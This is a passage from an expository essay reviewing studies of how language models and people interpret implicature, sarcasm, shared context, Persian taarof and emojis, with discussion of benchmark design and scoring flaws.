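### Tests from 2022 to 2024

Ruis and colleagues published an early test of language models in 2022. In one item, someone answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves", and the model has to decide whether this means yes or no. Models did better after developers trained them to follow instructions. That training didn't give them any senses, so at least part of their earlier shortfall had a cause other than a lack of senses.

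In 2023, Hu and colleagues compared models with people on irony, indirect requests, white lies and other kinds of non-literal language. According to *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026), the models matched people on conventional implicatures but fell short on those that depend more on context.

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues (2024) tested 250 people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B on irony, hints and other social reasoning, running each model in 15 separate chats. GPT-4 recognised irony better than people did, while the other two models did worse, according to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*. GPT-4 had trouble with faux pas, in which someone unknowingly says something hurtful. These models are now several generations old. But unless GPT-4 did well on irony because the test items were familiar, it could already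 interpret ironic remarks in short written stories at least as accurately as people did.

### Guessing games and paragraphs of theory

For *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 messages that a user might send to a chatbot. Ten implied a wish for information, ten implied a wish for guidance ("I don't know how to start this assignment"), and ten mainly expressed a feeling ("That was surprisingly fun"). Fifty-one people and five models sorted them. For expressive messages, GPT-4's scores tracked the proportions of people choosing that label with an R² of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This very high figure should be interpreted with some care.

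But GPT-4 chose the same label as most people for only 22 of the 30 messages. GPT-4o matched them on 26, and GPT-3.5 on 10, the number expected from guessing. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, had an R² of 0.83 on the expressive class but agreed with most people on only 16 messages. Noticing that a message expresses a feeling is also easier than working out what it implies, so the 0.97 is weak evidence about implicature in general.

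*On the Same Wavelength?* used a more demanding task, based on the party game Wavelength. One player sees a number on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue, and the other guesses the number. In one example, the scale ran from hot (0) to cold (100), the target was 70, and the clue was "early winter". People's guesses averaged 76. To guess well, a player has to know how cold early winter is and consider why the speaker didn't say "winter". The study recruited 708 people and tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

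The best models guessed about as accurately as people. The average guesses of the best model in each model family correlated with people's at more than 0.9. People's guesses varied more than the models' did, so the models predicted the typical listener better than the spread among listeners. Adding the Rational Speech Act calculation didn't make the models significantly better at guessing, but it improved the clues they gave.

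Other experiments tested whether models have relevant knowledge that they fail to use. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) used 520 of Hu's items, covering irony, metaphor, indirect requests, polite deceptions and broken conversational maxims. They put a short summary of Grice's theory or relevance theory in the prompt and told the model to use it to reason. For comparison, they also had the model answer directly or think step by step without a theory.

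The summary of Grice raised every model's accuracy by 3.2 to 9.6 percentage points, with the largest gain for Microsoft's phi-4. Just naming a theory raised larger models' scores by about one to three points. Scores on irony improved most. GPT-4o scored below people on irony under ordinary prompts but matched them when the prompts included the theories. A paragraph about maxims doesn't connect a model to anything outside language, so GPT-4o's initial errors on irony aren't evidence that it lacked the grounding to do better. Familiarity with the items can't explain the gain, because the items were the same under every prompt.

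Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, got a similar effect through training. In one of their examples, someone answers "Can you make a cake?" with "Can birds fly?", which means "obviously yes". They trained three small models on written explanations of why such answers mean yes or no. This raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points compared with training on the correct answers alone. The best of the three then performed about as well as Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o mini had written the explanations of the correct answers, so the improvement came from text that another language model produced.

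### When more thinking makes models more literal

Reasoning models write intermediate text, usually called thinking, before they answer. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how this deliberation affects implicature by changing only how much each model thought, while keeping its parameters fixed. In one item, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model has to say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes not all boys play. Both answers are defensible, since "yes" is the everyday interpretation and "no" is the strictly logical one.

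Qwen3-8B gave the everyday answer on 38.8% of these items without thinking and on 1.1% with thinking. Of the 40 open models in the study, 30 became more literal about "some", "or" or both. GPT-5 gave the everyday interpretation of "some" 20.6 percentage points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. But thinking made DeepSeek-V4 less literal about "some", and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the direction of the change depended on the answer format.

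To see where the change happened, Kou and colleagues cut off the model's thinking at various points and forced an answer. Qwen3-8B gave the everyday interpretation 36% of the time at the start and 52% after 128 tokens, but almost never by the end. It usually reached the everyday interpretation, then reasoned its way to a different one. If a user tells such a model that "some of the tests failed", its reply may leave open whether all of them did.

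Thinking had the opposite effect on hints that depend on context. Qwen3-8B became 17.5 percentage points more accurate on one set of indirect answers and also improved on figurative language. These results don't fit the idea that more effort produces more implicatures of every kind. Kou and colleagues prefer the account that listeners take "some" to mean "not all" by default, then cancel this reading if it conflicts with a check of the literal meaning. They did not test people on the same items, so the study doesn't measure how far any model is from a human reader.

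A lack of grounding doesn't explain why the same parameters give the everyday answer 38.8% of the time in one setting and 1.1% in another. Training also affects how often models give that answer. In the OLMo 3 family, the rate for "some", measured without thinking, fell from 75.6% to 39.7% after developers trained the model on written-out reasoning. Such training may teach models to treat ordinary sentences as logic problems.

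The same explanation may apply to the results of Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* that literal answers result from a lack of grounding. They tested 313 people and 25 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on newly written sentences with "if" in four languages. In one item, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, but nobody has mowed it. More than 88% of people's answers to items like this were the equivalent of "Paul didn't get the money", because people took "if" to mean "only if". Strict logic doesn't settle whether he got it, since Mary never said what would happen if he didn't mow the lawn.

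In another item, Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", and John isn't hungry. The expected answer is that the pizza is there anyway, but people gave it only 57% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ten other models mostly kept to strict logic and failed on both kinds of sentence. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B, took every "if" to mean "only if". Llama 3.3 therefore gave the expected answer 97% of the time for sentences like the lawn one, but only 17% for sentences like the pizza one.

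The models were clearly less flexible than people, which supports the claim about performance for this kind of sentence. There is weaker support for the explanation that models lack people's experience of conversation. None of the 25 models has that experience, so its absence can't explain why Llama 3.3 scored 97% on the lawn sentences and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11%. Llama 3.3 was also trained only on text, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was trained on text, images and sound. The questions began "Based on what Mary says, is it true that...", which sounds like a logic exam and may have encouraged strict answers.

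### Familiar questions, new questions and real conversations

A model can score well on an old test because its training data included the questions. Chun and colleagues describe a warning from research on false beliefs, which tests whether a reader can track what a character wrongly believes. GPT-4 reportedly solved 95% of the standard problems, but performance collapsed after trivial changes, such as making a container transparent.

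Some recent benchmarks still reuse old questions. *AwarenessBench* (2026) takes its pragmatic questions from datasets published in 2023 and 2024, leaving out those that three older models all answered correctly. This filter makes the test harder, but it doesn't remove questions that a newer model has memorised. It also favours questions that are hard for models, whether or not people find them hard, so a low score is not evidence that models do worse than people. The Wavelength study is less vulnerable to memorisation. Its scales come from a published game, but the researchers chose the targets and collected the clues themselves, so a model could not have learned from earlier text that "early winter" stood for 70.

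Chun and colleagues wrote 300 new scenes involving sarcasm, passive aggression and other indirect speech. In one, much like "Sure 🙂", a junior employee tells a manager, "Sure, I'll handle the extra work this weekend." The model has to choose which of eight emotions the speaker feels. The best of seven models, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 19%. Chun and colleagues compare these scores with a human figure of 54%.

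That comparison exaggerates the gap. The 54% is how often the annotators reached a majority, not a person's score on the test. Three people labelled each scene, and their overall agreement was low (a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With eight emotions to choose from, this implies that any two annotators agreed only about a third of the time. When one speaker says "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again", the three annotators chose sadness, surprise and joy, and the official answer was sadness.

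The scoring also penalised models for their formatting. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13%, but the scoring program could not read 37% of its answers and counted them as errors. The model got about 21% of the rest right. Ten answers across the models were just the word "sarcasm". The researchers converted these to "disgust" because sarcasm was not on the list of emotions, so a model could identify the sarcasm and still be marked wrong.

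However, the models did worst on sarcasm, averaging 15%, even though the annotators agreed most on it. If uncertainty about the right answer were the only problem, the models should have done best on sarcasm.

A 2026 study by Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, also tested sarcasm. In it, 211 students and several models rated sentences such as "I love your shirt, for now" on 40 qualities, including how positive or concerning they were. GPT-4's average ratings for each type of sentence mostly correlated with people's at 0.6 to 0.9. All the models matched people less well on which individual sentences resembled each other, and larger and newer Gemma models were no closer to people on this measure.

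Real conversations are harder for models than scripted ones. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 implicatures, including 144 hints from scripted exchanges, and 50 hints and 46 uses of "some" from transcripts of real telephone conversations. In one telephone hint, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", implying that they play golf near home. The table shows how often people and the best model for each kind of dialogue recognised the hints.

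| | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted exchanges | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 with thinking) |
| Real conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The researchers scored people and models differently. Five people rated how likely each implied statement was, and the group counted as recognising it if their average rating, adjusted for how each person used the scale, was above zero. The models had to choose between "true" and "false". A cautious reader might think it fairly likely that the speaker plays golf near home without being ready to call it true. That reader would pass on the rating scale but could fail the true-or-false test, so part of the 18-point gap on real conversations may reflect caution.

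Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also measured whether readers change their minds when a speaker cancels a hint, as when the golfer later says, "Unfortunately the house is taking up time." This test depends less on a reader's caution, because the reader only has to judge the implied statement less likely than before. On real conversations, people passed 92% of the time and the best model, Qwen3 32B with thinking, passed 84%. This smaller gap is probably better evidence of a real difference. When readers had to recognise the hint first and then revise it, people passed 72% of the time and the same model 40%, but the difference in scoring again affects that measure.

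Their study also found that models can score well without working out what a speaker implies. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B accepted every implied "not all" statement even when the researchers removed the sentence that implied it. Statements such as "not all places tax them" are usually true, so a model can accept them from general knowledge. Writing new test items doesn't prevent this, because a model can still guess the answer to a question it has never seen. Researchers have to check whether the model's answer changes when the sentence carrying the implication is removed.

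The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.4, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek-V4, so the studies don't show how well the strongest systems of late 2026 interpret irony, sarcasm and indirect requests.

### Whether Grice is the right yardstick

In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, the philosopher Vít Gvoždiak (2025) objects to judging language models by theories made for people. He thinks Grice's theory is a poor fit for systems that predict text because it assumes partners with intentions and a shared purpose. He finds the Rational Speech Act framework more suitable because it treats communication as a problem of choosing the best utterance or interpretation. He also objects that comparing models with humans puts the model in a human's place and pays too little attention to how people change the way they communicate with machines.

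A related problem is deciding what counts as a correct answer. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* distinguishes ideal logical competence from the understanding people show in ordinary communication. A model that says nobody can tell whether Paul got his €50 meets the logical standard but not the ordinary one. When Kou and colleagues told models to judge whether a sentence was true, the literal answer became the correct one.

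Models' performance should still be judged by the ordinary standard, because people who write hints expect them to be interpreted in the ordinary way. Someone who tells a chatbot "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" wants help with the laptop, and doesn't care whether the model works that out through Grice's steps or in a way that no person would. Gvoždiak's objection does weaken the case that a model's errors show it lacks a human ability, since the model may fail for reasons that a theory of human conversation doesn't describe.

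The objection is stronger against using these tests to settle the claim about understanding. Grice described hearers who recognise that a speaker intends them to draw a conclusion. A defender of the argument can say that a model only predicts what such a hearer would conclude, and a multiple-choice score can't refute this. But the defender then needs a reason to think the model doesn't represent the speaker's intention, and a wrong answer about pizza doesn't provide one.

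Gvoždiak also describes what he calls "context frustration", in which people give a model more and more context, yet its grasp of the context gets worse, and they end up having to build the conditions for the conversation themselves. A friend who reads "I have an exam tomorrow" may already know which exam it is and whether the sender ever studies, while a chatbot may have to be told.

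## Shared history, situation and culture

A model may misinterpret a message because it lacks information that the recipient had, or because it has the information and fails to use it. Failing to use it is a weakness of the model, but the information may be missing only because someone pasted in a single line of the conversation.

Suppose the colleague's "Sure 🙂" follows one of these histories:

- Last week the colleague asked whether anyone had spare shifts, because they need the money. The smile is probably sincere.
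- The colleague has already covered two shifts this month, and the recipient has returned neither favour. The smile is probably resentful.
- The two of them make fun of their manager, who ends every email with 🙂. The smile is probably a joke about the manager.

The message is identical in all three cases, so a stranger or a model that saw only the message would have to guess what it meant. To find out whether a model lacks ability, researchers have to give it and a group of people the same history and compare their answers.

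Premise 3 is true of shared history in one sense, since nobody can reliably tell these three smiles apart without it. But the stranger lacks that history too, and nobody concludes that strangers don't understand smiles. Missing history therefore gives almost no support to the claim about understanding, though it gives some to the claim about performance, because a model often has less information than a friend does.

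### How people build common ground

Something is part of the two colleagues' common ground only if both of them know it and each knows that the other does. The recipient may well take the smile as friendly if they remember the unreturned favours but think the colleague has forgotten them.

In 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described communicative grounding, the process by which people add to their common ground as they talk. One person says something, and the other shows some evidence of understanding it, such as a nod, an "uh-huh" or an answer that fits. They continue until they understand each other well enough for their purpose, which takes more checking in air traffic control than in a checkout queue. An answer that doesn't fit exposes a misunderstanding. In a Marx Brothers routine, a woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he takes her literally and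 warns her that he is very ticklish, so she asks where he lives instead.

Text messages lack nods and tone of voice, but someone who asks a colleague for a favour and gets "Sure 🙂" back can still write, "Are you OK with that? I know it's the third time." Whatever the colleague answers, both now know that the person asking has noticed the repeated favours.

### A thumbs-up for 87 tonnes of flax

In one Canadian court case, earlier messages helped settle what an emoji meant. According to CTV News' *Appeal dismissed in Sask. 'thumbs up' emoji case*, an employee of South West Terminal texted a Saskatchewan farmer named Achter a photograph of a signed contract on 26 March 2021, with the words "Please confirm flax contract." Achter replied only with 👍. His company did not deliver the 87 tonnes of flax specified in the contract, and his side argued that the emoji had only acknowledged receipt of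 the text.

A court decided in 2023 that the emoji counted as acceptance of the contract and awarded the buyer about 82,000 Canadian dollars. The province's Court of Appeal upheld the decision two to one on 16 December 2024, as the E-TIPS Newsletter reported. In July 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada refused permission for a further appeal in *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd* (2025).

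In *Thumbs-Up Emoji Formed Binding Sales Contract in Canada*, the law professor Goldman discusses an appeal ruling that a seller, Achter, had agreed to a contract by texting 👍. The majority accepted that the emoji doesn't always mean "I agree", but Achter had formed earlier contracts with the same buyer by replying "looks good", "ok" or "yup" to similar texts. Goldman thinks the court might have been less confident if the two had never dealt with each other. The dissenting judge agreed that a thumbs-up can signal approval, but did not think it met the legal requirement for a signature.

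The judges had no part in these dealings. They interpreted the emoji by reading the earlier messages, which a model could also read. But their question was easier than that of someone who receives "Sure 🙂" from a colleague and wonders whether the colleague is annoyed. Lawson Lundell, a Canadian law firm, describes the legal test as whether a reasonable observer who knew the relevant circumstances would conclude that the gesture accepted a binding agreement. The judges therefore didn't have to determine what Achter privately had in mind. The recipient wants to know what the colleague is thinking, and no record of past messages fully determines that.

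### What strangers miss

Most tests of emotion recognition count a guess as correct if it matches what other readers think. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked guesses against the writers' own answers. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their posts expressed, or chose "neutral". For each post, three people who shared the writer's age group, gender and race guessed the writer's answers, as did three people who differed on at least two of these traits. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also guessed.

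In the table, precision is the share of the emotions a reader chose that the author had also chosen, and recall is the share of the emotions the author chose that the reader also chose. F1 combines the two. Each figure is an average over the emotions.

| Readers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
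| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models found half of the authors' emotions, while people found just over a quarter, with about the same precision. Part of this gap may be due to low effort by the human readers, who earned two dollars for a batch of five to ten posts. Some may have stopped after ticking one or two emotions. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim about performance, at least when models are compared with human strangers.

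Neither the readers nor the models did well, mostly because they lacked information. One author wrote, "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove," and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism, which readers largely missed. Many other misread posts came from Reddit discussions that the readers couldn't see. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. The study included no readers who knew the authors, so it doesn't show how much better a friend would have done.

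### Overhearing a conversation

Someone can also follow a whole conversation and still understand less than the people in it. In 1989 Michael Schober and Herbert Clark had one person describe a series of picture cards so that a partner could put matching cards in the same order, over several rounds with the same cards. Other people listened to recordings and tried to do the partner's job. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. The partners were almost always right. The overhearers matched about 80% of the cards in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who began listening in the third round got only 68–73%, even when they could pause the recording.

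Listeners who joined late had missed the conversations in which the pairs agreed on names for the cards. Overhearers who listened from the start heard every word the partners heard, but they still did worse than the partners because they couldn't ask "which one?" when a description confused them. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) cites Clark's argument that most people in psychological experiments on language are overhearers too. Theories based on those experiments may therefore describe how people overhear rather than how they converse. A model asked to interpret a pasted exchange between two colleagues is also an overhearer.

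Wang and colleagues gave seven vision-language models the same kind of task, using unpublished recordings from 2001 in which ten pairs of students matched pictures of baskets and dogs over four rounds. Each model received the transcript of a round and a picture of 13 numbered objects, and had to list the ten the pair had discussed. The students had matched every card correctly. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged between 46% and 77%, depending on the round and the objects, and the open models did much worse. The fair comparison is with human overhearers, but none took this version of the test. They would probably have scored below 100%.

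Missing information doesn't explain the models' other results. They did not improve consistently as they read more rounds by the same pair, although the human overhearers in 1989 did. When GPT-4o received all four transcripts at once, which gave it more of the pair's common ground, its accuracy in rounds two to four fell by 14 to 26 percentage points.

More information can also make a model more likely to assume wrongly that two speakers mean the same thing. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) used conversations in which one person guides another along a route, but their maps differ slightly. If one map has two parked vans and the other has one, both people can say "the parked van" and mean different vans. The model had to judge whether the speakers had the same landmark in mind. Given only the text of the conversation, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 68% of the cases in which they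 did not. When also given both maps, it recognised only 52% of those cases, while its accuracy on cases in which they did rose from 59% to 82%.

Describing the maps in words had nearly the same effect, so the pictures weren't the problem. The model seems to have assumed that if both people could have meant a landmark, they both did. This model is small, and the pattern varied among the study's other four models. The equivalent mistake with "Sure 🙂" would be to assume that the colleague knows why the recipient needs the evening off, just because the recipient told the chatbot.

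### When the model is a partner

A model that takes part in a conversation can ask questions, which an overhearer can't. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the matching task with 89 pairs, each made up of two people, two copies of GPT-5.2, or a person and a copy of GPT-5.2. The director described 12 baskets, and the matcher had to pick them out from 16. Each pair did the task four times with the same baskets and could exchange as many messages as they liked.

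| Director and matcher | Average change in accuracy per round |
|---|---|
| Two people | +4.0 points |
| Human director, GPT-5.2 matcher | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 director, human matcher | −15.3 points |

People who do this task together usually shorten their descriptions while keeping the important words, so a long description of a basket becomes a two-word name that both recognise. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, it shortened its descriptions about as quickly as human directors did, after being prompted to be concise, but it reused fewer of the earlier words each round. A short label is useful only if the partner has already accepted it, which probably explains why the human matchers got worse.

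GPT-5.2 received the full record of what both partners had written, so this is a failure to use information it had. But Zeng and colleagues used the model's lowest reasoning setting to keep its replies quick. Although the prompt had it write out some reasoning before each message or move, the experiment doesn't show what it could do at a higher setting.

In ordinary use, models also tend to respond as if common ground already exists. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, had models write the next turn in conversations from teaching, emotional support and persuasion. The models' turns were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. Training on human preferences made these questions and acknowledgements even rarer.

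In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined logs of real conversations with chatbots. Users asked for clarification in about 6% of their turns and the chatbots in about 2%. In another set of conversations, where a person played the assistant, that person also asked for clarification in about 2% of turns. The clearer difference was in misunderstandings, which users corrected in 18% of their turns with chatbots and 3% with human assistants, though the conversations differed in other ways too.

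The same study collected about 1,700 real requests, some of which needed a clarifying question, and tested models on part of the set. One request was just "I need to remove a heart." GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that period asked a suitable question in about 2% of the cases that needed one. Instructing a small Llama model to ask whenever a separate model predicted trouble raised its overall accuracy to 54%, compared with an average of about 23% for the unaided models. The small model could therefore ask useful questions, but usually didn't unless prompted.

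Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, came to a similar conclusion after testing ten models up to GPT-4.1. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so they were worse at recognising ambiguity than the title suggests. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards a confident answer more than a clarifying question.

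The habit persists in some newer systems. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as the place or period from requests to three research agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4. Most often the agents did not mention that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their reports cited evidence as accurately as before but were less likely to answer what the user wanted to know.

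When someone pastes a colleague's "Sure 🙂" into a chatbot and asks what it means, the most useful reply may be to ask whether the colleague has done them any favours lately. A chatbot that confidently interprets the message without asking is guessing, as a stranger would be.

### What memory changes

Many chatbots now keep notes on earlier conversations, which can supply history that a single message lacks. But a note that someone mentioned something doesn't show that both sides agreed to it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested this difference with 160 scenarios. In one, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches on the user's behalf. The user accepts in one version, and ignores the offer and changes the subject in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version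 and check with the user in the second. It got credit only if it handled both versions correctly.

Four models scored between 3% and 14% when given the whole conversation history. They were the smaller, cheaper versions of current models, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-Flash. The best score with any of four memory systems was 23%. In 71% of the errors made with the full history, the model had the evidence it needed. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek's model scored 16% from the full history, but 73% when the researchers listed the proposals and stated whether the user had accepted each one. It could act on agreements that had been identified for it, but it rarely found them itself in months of conversation.

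Chen and colleagues also looked at the notes kept by two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. The agents recorded between 86% and 100% of the ignored proposals they stored as confirmed information or facts about the user. A chatbot with this fault could suggest that a colleague is annoyed, get no reply from the user, and later treat the annoyance as established.

The study did not test people, who also sometimes take silence for consent. But its results count against the idea that models misread situations only because they are given too little information.

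Some writers think a model can't have common ground however much it remembers. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that common ground consists of facts, while language models have only patterns of words. This argument applies premise 2 to shared situations and needs the same defence as before. The paper also argues that a model may switch from one set of assumptions to another in the middle of an utterance. That claim can be tested, and GPT-5.2's changing descriptions of baskets fit it.

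Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, are more cautious. They note that when a model and a person converge on the same descriptions, it may still be unclear whether their agreement reflects any common ground. The claim about understanding therefore remains open, and counting a model's clarifying questions can't settle it, even if future models ask as many as people do.

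### Manners that nobody writes down

Strangers can share common ground if they belong to the same culture. At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say, "Be my guest this time." A visitor might thank him and get out, but an Iranian passenger would know to insist on paying. The offer is an example of taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which people decline what they want, offer what they don't expect to give, and play down compliments.

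Etiquette guides, fiction and explanations for foreigners record some of this. They are less likely to record how many times to refuse a cup of tea, or the look that shows the offer is now sincere. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) says that Persian speakers learn taarof through years of immersion and other people's reactions rather than formal instruction.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 450 short role-plays with some help from GPT-4, and five native speakers reviewed them. Persian custom calls for taarof in 70% of the role-plays, and taarof would be out of place in the rest. For example, a chief executive shouldn't refuse a traditional drink that an employee has brought for everyone. Five models and 33 people answered in English, with each person given a sample of 30 role-plays. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version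 of Llama with extra training on Persian text.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

People from another culture did no better than the best models. Each group had only 11 people, so the percentages are rough, but the outsiders scored much lower than native speakers.

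These scores understate what the models can do. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's accuracy where taarof was expected rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. DeepSeek V3 did better in Persian than the heritage speakers had done in English. Stating the country had much less effect than changing the language. The English scenarios said that the conversation took place in Iran, but the three larger models did about as well when the researchers deleted this.

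Gohari Sadr and colleagues attribute the low English scores to a bias towards Western directness. An automatic classifier rated 84% of Llama 3's answers as at least somewhat polite, but only 42% of its answers met Persian expectations in situations that called for taarof. The models did best on gifts, which Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also recommends refusing at first, so they may have learned that rule from several traditions. But developers also train chatbots to be direct and accommodating, so one that accepts every offer may be following that training rather than any country's manners. The improvement in Persian fits the cultural explanation better, since the developers' training presumably applied in both languages.

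All these models date from 2024, and one Iranian custom can't represent etiquette worldwide. The non-Iranian participants' results are still a useful test of premise 3. These participants had bodies, feelings and a lifetime of conversations, yet they misjudged more than half of the situations that called for taarof. They had never learned the custom, which a language model can at least partly learn from Persian text.

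## How people and models interpret emojis

People also follow unwritten customs when they use emojis. *Individual differences in emoji comprehension* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that Chinese internet users seldom send the happy emoji to express happiness and instead use it for negative meanings such as sarcasm. "Sure 🙂" could therefore seem cold to a colleague in Shanghai but friendly to one in Leeds. Researchers need to know how people read an emoji before they can tell whether a model misreads it, and people often disagree.

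### How far people agree

People from the same culture disagree as well. In *“Blissfully Happy” or “Ready to Fight”*, Miller, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2016) surveyed people about different companies' drawings of popular emojis. When two participants rated the same drawing, they disagreed 25% of the time about whether it was positive, neutral or negative. Participants disagreed more often when they rated different platforms' drawings of an emoji. According to The Daily Dot, the survey had 334 participants and covered 22 emojis on five platforms. For 40% of the emojis, two people's ratings typically differed by at least 2 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

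*On the Context-Free Ambiguity of Emoji* (2022) reports a study in which people described 1,289 emojis in words, without seeing them in a message. The researchers measured how far apart the words were in meaning, so that "hot" and "fire" counted as close. People agreed completely on 16 emojis, but their descriptions of 55 others varied about as much as 30 words drawn at random from everyone's answers.

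Chen and colleagues compared 270 English and 253 Chinese adults in 2020 and 2021. Each participant chose one of six labels for each of 24 emoji faces, which showed six emotions as drawn by four companies. The table shows how often they chose the label the researchers expected for the faces from two of those companies.

| Face | Apple, English | Apple, Chinese | WeChat, English | WeChat, Chinese |
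|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 99% | 95% | 96% | 94% |
| Surprised | 98% | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Sad | 99% | 61% | 91% | 57% |
| Angry | 95% | 73% | 74% | 82% |
| Disgusted | 46% | 39% | 50% | 63% |
| Fearful | 46% | 43% | 54% | 30% |

English participants chose the expected label more often overall, but Chinese participants did better on three of the faces from WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Neither group did well on disgust or fear. Older participants chose the expected label less often for four of the emotions, by roughly three to six percentage points for every ten years of age. Women chose the expected label slightly more often than men for four emotions.

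Chen and colleagues call these figures "accuracy", but they point out that Chinese participants may score lower because they use the emojis differently. Someone whose friends never send a particular face to express sadness isn't wrong to choose another label for it.

The figures for the sad face suggest that a community's habits can matter more than the drawing. Changing the drawing altered the percentage by at most eight points within each country, while the same drawing produced gaps of 34 to 40 points between the countries. The angry face is less clear, because English participants recognised Apple's version 21 points more often than WeChat's.

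Generations within one country also read emojis differently. Wu, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Is there an intergenerational discrepancy in the comprehension and aesthetic preference*, surveyed 369 WeChat users about a goodbye emoji. Middle-aged and older people tended to read it as "goodbye" or "see you later", while younger people often read it as speechlessness or the end of a friendship. Everyone saw the same picture, so the younger users must have learned the second meaning from how people send it.

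Wu and colleagues also describe earlier research on smiling emojis. Whether young readers took a smile as ironic was related to the sender's age and relationship with the recipient, but for older readers the sender's age made no difference. Another study they cite found that the 150 most popular emojis have largely the same meanings in American English, British English, Spanish and Italian. One exception was the wrapped gift 🎁, which British users interpreted as a Christmas present and Americans generally did not.

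Like the taarof results, these findings weaken premise 3 for cues whose meaning depends on custom. Readers have to learn such a custom from how people use the emoji, and text contains many examples of such use.

### Why one correct answer can mislead

Most tests give each item a single correct answer, often the one most people chose, though that majority may be small. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) examines a collection of texts in which three to five people labelled each text with emotions from 28 categories. The labellers all chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the texts, and for 6.3% no two people shared any label. The paper therefore compares how people and models spread their answers over the categories, without treating either as correct.

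Suppose 60 of 100 readers think the message "Sure 🙂" is friendly and 40 think it is cold. If the answer key says "friendly", a model that always gives the most common reading scores 100%, while people average 60%. The model would seem to understand the emoji better than people do, although its answer doesn't reflect their disagreement. A second model that answered "cold" would score zero, even though 40 readers gave the same answer. Someone about to reply would be helped most by knowing that the message could easily be either, but that answer earns no credit on a test with one correct answer.

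People vary even more when they choose an emoji themselves. In *EmoStance*, Jin, Ge and Tian (2026) had three people each pick an emoji from a list of 136 for each of 120 lines of dialogue. The three never all picked the same emoji. Two of them agreed on 39 lines, and all three differed on the other 81. If one person's choices were treated as the correct answers, the other two would be marked wrong on most lines.

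Researchers can reduce the problem by giving enough context to make one interpretation clearly better. They can then change the context and test whether the reader's interpretation changes too.

### One emoji in two contexts

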